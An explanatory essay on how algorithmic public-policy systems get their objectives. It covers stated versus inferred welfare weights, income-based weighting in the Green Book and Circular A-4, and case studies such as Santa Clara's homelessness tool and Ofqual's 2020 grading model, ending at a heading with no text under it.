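# Stating or inferring the objectives of algorithmic public-policy systems

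## What the objective of a policy system is and where it comes from

An algorithmic public-policy system is a fixed procedure, usually software, that helps a public body decide who gets a scarce benefit or who faces a burden such as detention or investigation. Some consist of a few rules that officials wrote by hand. Others are machine-learning models, which find patterns in records of past cases and use them to make predictions about new ones. Public bodies use these systems to choose families for cash transfers, homeless people for housing, patients for donated organs and defendants for release before trial.

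Any algorithmic policy system favors some results over others. Its objective is the result it serves, defined precisely enough to rank one decision above another. An agency may write the objective down before the system is used, analysts may estimate it later from past decisions, or the builders may inherit it with their data and never discuss it. Where the objective comes from affects how easily the public can find out whose values the system reflects, and change them.

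### From a score to a decision

A typical system turns what the agency knows about a person (income, age, earlier stays in a shelter) into a score. The agency ranks people by score and serves them from the top until it runs out of money, beds or staff. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) gives the general form of such a rule, in which a client receives a certain amount of the resource if and only if the client has some attribute. Often the agency cannot observe the attribute yet, as when it wants to help job seekers who would otherwise still be out of work in a year. A model then predicts the attribute, and the rule uses the prediction instead.

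An agency that ranks categories of people must still decide how to allocate awards among them. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two methods. In hierarchical prioritization, the agency serves the highest category in full before the next, and if the budget runs out partway through a category, everyone in that category has the same chance of an award. In weighted prioritization, each category gets a fixed share of the budget.

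Suppose an agency has 40 grants for 100 households, with 20 in severe need, 30 in moderate need and 50 in mild need. Under the hierarchical rule, every severe case gets a grant, moderate cases have a two in three chance, and mild cases get nothing. Under a weighted rule that reserves 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the grants for the three categories, the chances are 80, 47 and 20 per cent. Emergency departments often use the hierarchical rule for triage. Some public housing and vaccine programmes use the weighted rule because officials want to avoid excluding any group entirely.

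### Purpose, objective, target variable and constraints

Discussions of these systems often conflate four things, which an example from Santa Clara County, California, helps to separate. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley 2021), a research survey that concentrates on American local government, describes a homelessness tool used there. The tool draws on data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will become expensive users of public services in the next year. The idea is to reduce costs by giving those people priority for permanent housing.

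The purpose is the general aim that a law or political decision gives a programme, here to house homeless people. Many rankings are compatible with it. The objective is narrower. In Santa Clara, it is to lower public spending by housing the people who cost the most. The target variable is the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict, here whether a person becomes a high-cost user within the year. The constraints are the limits on what the agency can do, such as the number of flats, discrimination law and the data it may collect.

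Someone has to choose at each step from purpose to target. Levy and colleagues allow that cost may be a justifiable target, since people who cost a lot may also need a lot, and the savings may pay for help to others. But the tool could pass over young people, who cost little now but may cost and suffer more later. It could also pass over women, immigrants and minorities if their costs are lower for reasons unrelated to need. The tool's creators called it "a fair, objective tool for triage", but this can be true at best only after someone has chosen which outcome to predict.

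Small differences in how a problem is formulated can reverse a ranking. Levy and colleagues cite work by Abebe and co-authors on subsidies that protect households against sudden losses of income. Even with the same aim and instrument, slightly different but plausible formalizations of the problem could completely reverse the order in which households should receive help.

A specific goal is not always an objective. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited. A pledge to cut rough sleeping by a third in two years could meet that standard, but a housing officer could not use it to decide whether the next flat should go to the person who has slept outside longest or to the one who is easiest to house.

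Some systems have an objective but no target variable. Lee and co-authors, whose work Levy and colleagues also describe, built an algorithm for a nonprofit that distributes food donations. They combined the priorities of the people involved, and the algorithm applies those priorities directly, so there is no correct answer to measure its errors against.

Constraints can matter as much as the objective. If the 40 grants in the earlier example are cut to 20, a moderate case's chance of getting one under the hierarchical rule falls from two in three to zero, even though the ranking is unchanged. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) treats the data, the utility function (the objective in mathematical form) and the limit on numbers served as decisions a planner makes before an algorithm is used to find the best rule.

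### Welfare functions, weights and effects

Economists have a vocabulary for objectives of this sort. A social welfare function is a formula that combines the wellbeing of many people into one number, so that an analyst can compare policies. The simplest example adds up everyone's wellbeing. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, a paper that sets out a method for estimating the values consistent with an allocation, use a weighted sum:

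S = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u is each household's wellbeing as defined in the policy, and w is the household's welfare weight, which sets how much a gain to that household counts relative to the same gain to another. If a poor household has a weight of 2 and a rich one has a weight of 1, a gain of 10 to the poor household counts as much as a gain of 20 to the rich one.

Wellbeing has several parts, such as consumption and health, and an outcome weight sets how much one kind of result counts relative to another. If preventing one day of a child's illness counts as much as 30 pesos of extra consumption, a grant that adds 100 pesos of consumption and prevents two sick days is worth 160 pesos.

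A treatment effect is the difference a programme makes to a person, compared with going without it. If a household spends 900 pesos on food with a grant and would have spent 800 without one, the treatment effect is 100 pesos. The people most in need can have smaller treatment effects than others. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on a Kenyan cash transfer in which the people who gained most were not always the poorest. Similarly, the Santa Clara tool predicts how much a person will cost, but the saving depends on how much less that person will cost once housed.

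A revealed preference is one an observer infers from choices, and a stated preference is one somebody expresses in answer to a question. For example, a housing office reveals a preference when it gives its last flat to a family ahead of a single man, and a resident states one by ticking "families first" in a survey. The office's choice is harder to interpret, because the office may care more about families or may just expect a family to gain more from the flat.

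### One grant, two groups

Suppose an agency has one grant and two applicants, a rural household and an urban one, and gives the grant to the rural household. If the agency is maximizing a weighted sum of wellbeing, the rural household's gain times its welfare weight must exceed the same product for the urban household. What the award implies about the weights therefore depends on how much each household would gain.

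| Gain to the rural household | Gain to the urban household | Rural weight, as a multiple of the urban weight, must exceed | A reading that fits the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | The agency favours rural households |
| 20 | 10 | 1/2 | The agency weights both equally |
| 40 | 10 | 1/4 | The agency gives rural households half the urban weight |

The rural household receives the award in every row, but the weights that could explain this depend on how much each household gains. If the gains are equal, the rural household must have a higher weight. If the rural household gains 20 and the urban household gains 10, equal weights are enough. If the rural household gains 40 and the urban household gains 10, the rural household comes first even at half the urban weight, because half of 40 is still more than 10. Björkegren and colleagues make the same argument about a programme that puts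 poor households first, which could reflect a higher weight on the poor, equal weights, or even a higher weight on the rich if the poor gain much more.

Each row gives only a lower bound. A rural weight ten times the urban one would also fit the last row, so that award alone cannot show that the agency disfavours rural households. To narrow the range, an analyst needs many decisions about households with different gains.

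VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), an article by the same three economists, points out that equal treatment can also hide a preference. If the agency tosses a coin when the rural household would gain 40 and the urban one 10, it may be giving urban gains four times the weight of rural gains. The toss is also consistent with a belief that everyone deserves the same chance, which a weighted sum of gains does not capture.

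The example separates a question of fact, how much each household gains, from a question of value, whose gains should count for more. People can agree about the gains and still disagree about how to weight them. Björkegren and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret PROGRESA, a Mexican cash-transfer programme that gave indigenous households high priority.

### Three sources of an objective

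A stated objective is one that an agency writes down and adopts before it uses the system. In 2017, Boston's public schools announced a $15,000 competition for an algorithm to reorganize bus routes and school start times. According to Levy and colleagues, the district wanted more efficient routes and a fairer spread of start times, because the existing ones disadvantaged minority and poorer families. It set health and safety as constraints. Anyone could check a proposed timetable against those goals.

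An inferred objective is an estimate of the objective that best explains past decisions. The analyst takes a ranking or a list of awards, estimates how much each person stood to gain, and looks for the weights that best fit the actual choices. Nobody needs to have had those weights in mind. Björkegren and colleagues note that the weights a policy implies can differ from the policymaker's own if the policymaker held different beliefs about the programme's effects. If officials chose the rural household in the example because they wanted to favour it, they may have thought that both households would gain 10, when the rural one in fact gains 40. An analyst who knows the true gains could explain the same award with equal weights.

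Finally, the objective can come in with the training data without anyone examining it. Diane Coyle notes in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that machine-learning algorithms need a precisely specified objective, while the aims of many policies are not explicit. If the agency has not chosen an objective, the model's builders in practice choose one when they pick a target variable.

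Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, wanted to forecast child abuse and neglect. These are hard to measure directly, so its screening tool instead predicted whether the county would receive another report about a child and whether the child would go into foster care. Levy and colleagues, drawing on a study by Eubanks, conclude that the tool predicted the behaviour of the agency and of the people who file reports. Those reports disproportionately concerned Black and biracial families.

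It is hard to know how often builders make such choices without noticing. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. They found that the staff kept renegotiating what the model should predict and rarely considered ethics explicitly when doing so. The case was a car loan project at one company, so the findings are only suggestive about public agencies.

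### Auditing a policy and running the next one

An inferred objective can be used to audit a policy or to make new decisions. In an audit, analysts estimate the weights behind an existing policy so that people can compare them with the policy's official aims or with public opinion. The estimate is not used to allocate anything. In deployment, an agency uses the inferred weights to rank future applicants.

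Deploying an inferred objective requires much stronger evidence than using it in an audit. A mistaken audit can mislead a debate, but critics can still answer it, while a mistaken objective in a live system sends help to the wrong people. An audit has served its purpose when it uncovers an unwelcome preference in past decisions, but a system that runs on the same weights applies that preference to every new case.

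Björkegren and colleagues recommend their method for auditing existing policies and designing future ones. When designing a policy, an analyst computes the weights that a draft rule implies, officials compare them with the values they want the policy to express, and the agency can revise the rule before anyone's benefits depend on it. An inferred objective becomes a stated one once an agency has examined and formally adopted it, as happened with the weights in US lung allocation.

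### Who chooses, who can object and who answers

The source of an objective affects who chooses the values in it. When American agencies make substantive policy decisions, administrative law often requires them to record their reasoning and involve the public, but procurement is often exempt from these requirements. Levy and colleagues relay Mulligan and Bamberger's warning that agencies tend to treat an algorithm as an internal purchase, and so may leave policy choices to an outside developer. The developer may not think it should question the brief.

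Writing an objective down lets people challenge it, though it may leave out what they care about. In Boston, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the competition with a plan that met the district's goals. People still fiercely opposed the plan, particularly because it would disrupt existing routes and start times, and the district partly abandoned it. Goodman, whose account Levy and colleagues follow, blames the consultation. The district asked people what they wanted in the abstract, but gave them no chance to adjust the model and too little information about its trade-offs.

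When officials have not stated their values, outsiders can sometimes infer them. VoxDev suggests that a local organization could audit a proposed vaccine allocation without the policymakers' permission and take the results to a public hearing. The audit would need credible estimates of how much different people gain from the vaccine, which may be hard to get without a trial.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for the result. When Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put high-level administrators ahead of frontline workers, staff blamed a "very complex algorithm" that "clearly didn't work right". According to Levy and colleagues, the algorithm did work, because it applied the rules that the decision-makers had chosen.

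## Writing the objective down before deployment

An agency that states its objective in advance has to decide which outcomes matter, over what period, whose outcomes count, how to combine them across people, and which limits to treat as fixed. In *No Data in the Void*, an essay on values in empirical policy research, Kasy (2019) argues that data cannot supply the goals and that evidence is useful only after someone has made choices of this kind. Finding the best policy is then a fairly straightforward mathematical problem.

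### Outcomes, period and people

A city with money for a training course for unemployed people could try to raise their earnings, get as many of them as possible into work, or widen the range of jobs open to them. Kasy similarly distinguishes between judging how well off people are by their achievements, by their resources, and by their options. A trainee who qualifies as a nurse but stays at home to care for a parent has gained options but no earnings.

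Even when almost everyone welcomes an outcome, judging it to be good can depend on a contested value. In the 1990s the United States expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages. The expansion won wide praise for giving money to the working poor and drawing more people into work. Kasy points out that the extra work counts as a benefit only if the working poor deserve more help than poor people without jobs. A conventional utilitarian, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, would prefer an unconditional basic income.

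The period over which effects are counted can decide whether a programme looks like a success. If the city's course lowers a trainee's earnings by 500 in the first year and raises them by 300 in each of the next three, the trainee is 500 behind after one year but 400 ahead after four. The UK government's Green Book tells officials to count costs and benefits over the whole life of a proposal and to discount them, which means giving later effects less weight than earlier ones.

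Governments also disagree about whose outcomes count. The Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget guides federal agencies on analysing regulations through a document called Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the 2023 version recommended a global point of view. Under that approach, if a rule cut pollution in Mexico, the analysis would count the reduction as a benefit.

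### Combining outcomes across people

The weighted sum described earlier needs a welfare weight for every person or group. An agency that mainly wants to decide how much priority the worst off should have can use a power mean instead, which needs only one number, p:

M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here u is each person's wellbeing, measured on a scale of positive values. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum if the population is fixed. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which ranks policies by the product of everyone's wellbeing. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum, which depends only on the worst-off person.

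These three cases can lead to three different decisions. In the table below, an agency chooses among plans that affect two people.

| Plan | Wellbeing of the two people | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 18 | **20** | 36 | 2 |
| Second | 5 and 13 | 18 | **65** | 5 |
| Third | 6 and 9 | 15 | 54 | **6** |

The first plan has the highest sum, although it leaves one person very badly off. The second has the highest product, and the third has the highest minimum but the lowest sum.

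A power mean implies welfare weights. A small gain to a person counts in proportion to that person's wellbeing raised to the power p − 1. A gain to someone with half as much wellbeing as another person therefore counts twice as much when p is 0 and four times as much when p is −1. Because the formula depends only on levels of wellbeing, it cannot favour one of two equally well-off households. An agency that wants to give indigenous households priority over others at the same level of wellbeing needs a weighted sum.

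### Weights based on income

Governments that publish welfare weights usually base them on income:

weight = (reference income / own income)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If η is 0, an extra pound counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, it counts twice as much for a household with half the income. A power mean applied directly to incomes implies weights of this form, with η equal to 1 − p.

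The current edition of the Green Book, dated February 2026, sets η at 1.3. The reference income is the national median, which the Green Book compares with the median income of the affected group, adjusting both for household size and make-up. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. Officials who apply the weights must also show the unweighted figures.

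The exact value of η can determine who gets help. Suppose household A has an income of 10,000 and would gain 900 from a grant, while household B has an income of 20,000 and would gain 2,000. If B's income is the reference, B's weight is always 1 and A's weight is 2^η.

| η | Weighted gain to A | Weighted gain to B | Who gets the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 2,000 | B |
| 1 | 1,800 | 2,000 | B |
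| 1.3 | 2,216 | 2,000 | A |

The choice switches when 900 × 2^η equals 2,000, which happens when η is about 1.15. A different reference income would multiply both weighted gains by the same factor, so the choice would not change. The calculation holds each household's weight constant, although the weight should fall slightly as the grant raises the household's income. Accounting for this lowers the switch point only to about 1.14.

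The Green Book calls a figure like this a switching value, the level an assumption would have to reach for the preferred option to stop being value for money. Publishing it is useful because critics can then argue about whether η is above or below 1.15 without agreeing on its exact value.

They would have reason to argue, because HM Treasury uses different elasticities for closely related purposes. Its figure for welfare weights is 1.3, but its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0 for comparing people at different dates, and also lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible. In the example, the grant would go to A under the welfare-weight figure but to B under the discounting figure.

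An agency should also explain why it chose its η. The Green Book presents 1.3 as an estimate, based on a review of international evidence, of how the value of money falls with income, so better evidence could correct it. Another agency might choose a higher η because it thinks inequality is wrong in itself, and no study of how people value money could refute that. The formula looks the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it which claim the agency is making.

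### A stated weight and its withdrawal

The United States adopted income-based weights only briefly. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes them as a new option in the 2023 revision of Circular A-4. That revision, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), used the same form of formula as the British guidance, with median income as the reference. Under the weights OMB proposed in its draft, which correspond to an η of about 1.4, a $100 benefit counted as $696 for a household on a quarter of the median income and $38 for a household on twice the median.

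Critics of the proposal argued that such comparisons between people had no scientific basis. They also objected that benefit-cost analysis would no longer test efficiency, meaning whether a rule's total benefits exceed its total costs. Supporters of weighting could reply that an unweighted total also rests on a value judgement, since it sets η at 0. Kasy similarly argues that leaving a decision to the market in effect weights people by their disposable income.

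The revised circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (White House, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). OMB rescinded the revised circular in February, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). In April, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 version of the companion guidance on federal programmes and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

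The weights therefore lasted less than a year for proposed rules. Because OMB had published them, opponents could say exactly what they disliked, and a new administration could remove them openly. Publishing an objective also makes it easy to reverse, which matters for any system that has to treat people consistently over many years.

### Turning the objective into an allocation rule

Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, judge an allocation policy by the weighted wellbeing it would produce, averaged across the population. If an agency knew how much each person would gain, it could easily find the best policy by ranking people on their gain multiplied by their welfare weight and divided by the cost of helping them.

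Nobody can observe a person's gain from a grant directly, because the same person cannot both receive it and go without it. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, proposed a way to choose a rule using data from a randomized experiment. The analyst lists the permitted rules, estimates how much welfare each would have produced in the experiment, and picks the one with the highest estimate.

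For example, a city might have used a coin toss to decide which applicants took its training course. To test the rule "serve people without a school diploma", the analyst keeps only the applicants whose treatment matched the rule, meaning people without diplomas who took the course and people with diplomas who did not. The coin toss produced a match about half the time, so each of these people stands for two applicants. If the city has chosen welfare weights, the analyst multiplies each person's outcome by their weight before averaging.

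Kitagawa and Tetenov applied their method to an experiment on a US job-training programme, using rules based on applicants' schooling and previous earnings. They measured the outcome as earnings over 30 months. That choice determines much of the objective, because it leaves out job satisfaction and anything that happens later, and gives a dollar the same weight whichever trainee earns it.

They also proved an upper bound on how much worse the chosen rule is expected to perform than the best rule on the list. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of participants halves it. It is larger when the list contains more complicated rules, because a flexible rule can fit chance patterns in the data.

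Many agencies have records from an existing programme but no experiment. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Athey and Wager, 2021) extended the approach to such records. Its method combines a model of people's outcomes with a model of who received the programme, so that errors in one partly offset errors in the other. In the simplest case, the records must contain every factor that affected both who took part and how they fared. If caseworkers picked the most motivated applicants but did not record motivation, the estimated effect of the course could include gains that those people would have made anyway.

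The agency's constraints determine which rules it considers. Athey and Wager allow for limits on budget and complexity, and for fairness requirements. A city might consider only rules that fit on one page, accepting somewhat lower welfare so that applicants can understand the rule.

It can be unclear whether a principle is a constraint or part of the objective. In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) discusses the principle that people who are alike in all relevant respects should receive the same treatment. Following the economists Atkinson and Stiglitz, he notes that some people see it as a consequence of maximizing welfare, while others see it as a separate value to balance against welfare or as a limit on what governments may do. A large enough benefit could justify an exception if the principle is a value to balance, but not if it is a limit. An agency that promises to treat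 like cases alike should therefore say which it means.

### The price of each weight

Officials may not know what a weight of 0.8 on a goal would mean in practice. A Pareto frontier can show them how much of one goal the agency must give up to get more of another. It is the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on another.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, studied a decision-maker who cares about both profit and social welfare. Each candidate has a predicted profit P and a predicted welfare effect W. The decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and computes a composite score, a single number that adds up the weighted attributes:

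score = (1 − α)P + αW

It then accepts every candidate whose score is at least zero. The score counts only profit when α is 0 and only welfare when α is 1. Varying α between 0 and 1 traces the frontier. At α = 0.8, the decision-maker would give up as much as four units of profit for one unit of welfare, since the weight on welfare (0.8) is four times the weight on profit (0.2).

Rolf and colleagues tried this on 39,817 YouTube videos. They based the profit score on the number of views and the welfare score on a model's estimate of how likely a video was to promote a debunked conspiracy theory. Starting from the policy that maximized engagement, they could raise average quality by 1.1 per cent by giving up 0.1 per cent of total engagement. At α = 0.8, raising quality by a further 0.3 per cent meant losing 5.2 per cent of engagement.

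These figures are estimates that depend on how well the model measures quality. Rolf and colleagues compared the curve with 541 hand-labelled videos and found a similar shape. They acknowledge that this check was probably too favourable, because the model was trained on the same videos.

A public agency could draw the same kind of curve for, say, total savings and help for the poorest applicants. Councillors could then choose between results rather than values of α. Boston's school district did not offer families that kind of choice when it consulted them on bus routes and start times.

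The same analysis shows that some constraints imply weights that are never stated. Rolf and colleagues proved that requiring a profit-maximizing lender to accept applicants from two groups at similar rates is equivalent to giving the disadvantaged group's members a positive welfare score and the advantaged group's members a negative one. The closer the two rates have to be, the larger the implied weight on welfare. An agency that adopts such a requirement has therefore implicitly decided how much profit, or some other goal, to give up for equality between the groups, even if it has never calculated the amount.

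### Frisch's interviews with politicians

Someone still has to choose a point on the frontier. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch thought economists could help elected politicians do this. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, *From Utopian Theory to Practical Applications*, he proposed interviewing politicians to work out their preference function, a formula for how much they valued different results for the national economy.

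Frisch expected an economist to draft the formula for the politicians, using what was already known about their views, and to refine it through interviews. For instance, the economist might ask whether a minister would accept slightly higher inflation for 10,000 more jobs, then change the numbers until the minister found it hard to choose. A computer would use the formula to find the best plan the economy allowed. If the politicians disliked the plan, the economist would revise the formula and try again.

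This procedure keeps preferences separate from predictions. When a minister rejects a plan, the economist can ask whether the formula misrepresents the minister's values or the minister wants something the economy cannot produce. The procedure also lets politicians react to concrete results, much as a Pareto frontier does.

A minister who keeps revising the formula until it produces a favourite project has not really stated an objective in advance. Politicians also disagree. An economist could prepare a formula for each party and compare the resulting plans, but parliament would still have to choose between them. Frisch's proposal also covers only politicians' preferences. Other researchers have questioned citizens directly, and one survey estimated the UK public's welfare function.

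### What a stated objective leaves open

An agency can state its objective clearly and still measure the wrong thing. Kasy gives the example of an employment agency whose algorithm maximizes the share of proposed matches that lead to a job. If job seekers face penalties for refusing a match, the algorithm may do well by sending them to jobs they are overqualified for. They would accept, but their wages would fall and they would lose skills. The share of successful matches is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and it can rise while workers become worse off.

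A more accurate prediction would not necessarily help. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they receive extra help. The number of passes does not show which students benefit most from passing or how the benefits are spread. Some selected students may decline the help, and others may learn to look like good candidates. The school could give more weight to some students' success, but it would need other information to predict how students will respond to the selection rule.

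Some disagreements remain even when everyone uses precise terms. Manski notes that the US Constitution refers to promoting the "general Welfare" without defining it, so economists have to guess what the public would want the term to mean. He has long used what he calls pragmatic welfare functions, based on a mixture of assumptions about society's values, studies of people's preferences, and the need to keep the mathematics manageable. He worries that the functions economists commonly study are far from people's varied preferences. For example, economists usually assume that people care only about their own situation, although experiments have found that many also care about how others fare.

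Manski also shows why a promise of equity needs more detail. Suppose a medical treatment cures 80 per cent of patients in one group and 40 per cent in another. If a hospital treats half of each group, it cures 40 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. To cure 30 per cent of both, it must treat 37.5 per cent of the first group and 75 per cent of the second. Unless it treats no one, the hospital cannot equalize both treatment and cure rates. Writing the objective as a formula forces the hospital to choose, and Manski expects this to reduce confusion without ending the disagreement.

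The agency may also be wrong about the effects of its decisions. Rolf and colleagues proved that the loss from using predicted scores in place of true ones is no greater than the weighted average of the errors in the profit and welfare scores. A decision-maker who puts more weight on welfare is therefore more exposed to errors in predicting it, and welfare is often harder to predict than profit. In a test on data about abalone, a shellfish, they treated catching older animals as better for the ecosystem. With 16 training examples, the predictions were so poor that putting any weight on welfare made welfare worse, but with 33 the method produced a useful trade-off.

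Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that credible assumptions often allow researchers to say only that an effect lies within some range, however large their sample. He criticizes policy analysts for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that depend on assumptions they cannot defend.

Suppose, in the earlier grant example, that the agency has settled on η = 1.3 but knows only that household A would gain between 700 and 1,100, and B between 1,600 and 2,400. A's weighted gain is then between about 1,724 and 2,709, which overlaps with B's range, so the agency still cannot say which household should come first, even though it has fully stated its values.

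It could limit its largest possible loss by dividing the grants between households like A and households like B. If it had many such pairs and always chose A, it could lose up to 676 units of weighted gain per grant compared with the better choice. If it always chose B, it could lose up to 1,109. Giving about 62 per cent of the grants to households like A would reduce the largest possible loss to about 420 per grant.

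Manski has shown that dividing people between two options in this way minimizes the largest possible loss in a simple case where the people look identical to the planner. They would have equal chances but receive different treatments, which Manski describes as equal treatment before the event but not after it. Americans accept this in jury selection and random tax audits, but not in income tax, where people with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same amount. An agency that wanted to divide its grants by lottery would have to decide whether an equal chance was enough.

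## The argument for leaving objectives unstated

An agency that states its objective has to settle disagreements it might otherwise have left alone. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* (*Science*), treat this as a serious difficulty for governments that use machine learning. People increasingly demand that agencies explain how their models reach decisions. Coyle and Weller think some of the hardest difficulties in doing so arise because making an objective explicit may expose trade-offs that a policy had obscured, although much of the discussion treats explanation as a technical problem.

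### Compromises and precise objectives

Coyle argues in her Brookings essay that many policies are compromises between people with different goals, who can agree on a measure because nobody makes them say exactly what they want it to achieve. A machine-learning algorithm needs a precise objective, so when an agency automates such a policy, somebody has to specify the goal that was left unstated. A clearer explanation of the model would not help, because the dispute is about what the policy is for.

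Her example is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic. Ministers could disagree about whether loans should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay, and still agree on the criteria for a loan. To automate the decision, they would have to choose among saving jobs, maximizing repayment and some mixture of the two.

In the invented figures below, three firms meet the criteria and each wants a loan of £100,000.

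| Firm | Jobs the loan would save | Expected repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Caterer | 60 | £50,000 |
| Printer | 30 | £88,000 |
| Software firm | 20 | £90,000 |

If there is enough money for all three, nobody has to rank them. If the last loan must go to either the caterer or the software firm, the choice depends on how much repayment the ministers would give up to save a job. The caterer would save 40 more jobs and repay £40,000 less, so it should get the loan if the ministers value a job at more than £1,000 of repayment. Coyle mentions weighting the two goals equally, but somebody must still decide how many pounds count as much as one job.

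The argument covers fewer systems than Coyle suggests. Without anyone specifying an objective, a computer could check whether each firm meets the criteria and hand out loans in order of application until the money ran out. The ministers need to specify one only if they want software to rank the eligible firms by merit or to learn its own criteria from data. Coyle herself sees little difficulty where the people running a system and the people it affects want the same thing, as when a bank and its customers both want to prevent fraud.

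### Agreement without a shared reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described this kind of compromise 25 years earlier, in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that people in legal disputes try to agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on a fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. This description fits one of Coyle's examples, in which people who disagree about whether justice should aim at retribution or rehabilitation may still agree on sentencing guidelines.

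Sunstein considers such agreements an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect. The loser of a case decided on narrow grounds does not have to hear a court reject their deepest convictions. In his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein extends the idea to democratic discussion. He quotes John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, who thought people with different ultimate standards could often agree on secondary ends.

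Sunstein's account also helps those who want agencies to state their objectives, since people can accept a formula for different reasons. One minister might value a job at £1,000 because unemployment costs the Treasury money, and another because work gives people dignity. The formula would then be an incompletely theorized agreement too.

But agreeing on a formula commits ministers to more than agreeing on a single case. Ministers who settle on £1,000 after comparing a caterer with a software firm have also settled on it for casinos, arms manufacturers and every other applicant. One of them may later discover that the formula favours firms he would never have agreed to help. If they had decided case by case, they could have stopped when they reached those firms and looked for a narrower agreement.

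### The 2020 exam grades in England

Coyle's main example of an algorithm without well-defined goals is the one that produced school grades in 2020. In March of that year, the government cancelled England's summer exams, including the A levels that universities use to select students, because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each student would most likely have achieved and for a ranking of the students in each subject.

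Taken together, the teachers' grades were implausibly high. According to Ofqual's technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the top grade, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the grades unchanged would have penalized students whose teachers were strict.

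Ofqual had more confidence in the teachers' rankings than in their estimated grades. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimates were accurate and a third were too high, but the correlation between estimated and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85. Ofqual therefore kept each school's ranking and recalculated the grades. For each subject at each school, its model predicted a distribution of grades from the school's past results, adjusted for changes in students' prior attainment. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

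The table shows how this could affect an imaginary class of 20 at a school with enough past students for the model to work in full.

| Grade | Students given it by their teachers | Students given it by the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 6 |

Eleven of the 20 students would get one grade lower than their teachers had given them, and none would get a higher grade. Even if the best student deserved an A*, the model could not award one, because it had predicted none for the school.

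Ofqual reported that 96.4 per cent of the calculated grades matched the teacher's grade or were within one grade of it. In the imaginary class the figure would be 100 per cent, although more than half the students lost a grade. A drop of one grade can be enough for a student to lose a university place.

Ofqual chose the model from several candidates, mainly for how accurately it predicted students' grades in earlier years. It also considered the effects on groups protected by equality law, and whether exam boards could run the model and schools could understand it. In tests on 2019 results, the model's predictions were within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A levels. A model can do well on that test and still predict too low a grade for an exceptional student at a weak school.

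Students at improving schools got no credit for the trend either. Ofqual left trends out because few schools sustain them. In GCSEs, the exams that students usually take at 16, only 0.8 per cent of schools improved by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016.

The model gave more weight to teachers' grades where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past entries, because past results are a poor guide to how a handful of students will do. Teachers tended to be generous, so students in small classes benefited. Coyle notes that this spared affluent private schools, while the model lowered many thousands of teachers' grades, particularly at state schools in low-income areas.

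Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, but Ofqual and Coyle may be using different baselines. Coyle compares the results with the teachers' grades. When Ofqual chose the model, it compared the gaps between types of school with those in previous years. A model that reproduced existing gaps could pass Ofqual's check and still lower more of the teachers' grades at poorer schools than at others.

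On 17 August 2020, after a few days of protest, the government decided to stop using the calculated grades as the sole basis for results (Ofqual, *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020*, 2020). Students instead received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). This meant giving up on keeping results in line with earlier years. Ofqual had warned that inflated grades would be unfair to students from the years before and after, who would compete with the 2020 group for jobs and university places.

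### What Ofqual had said beforehand

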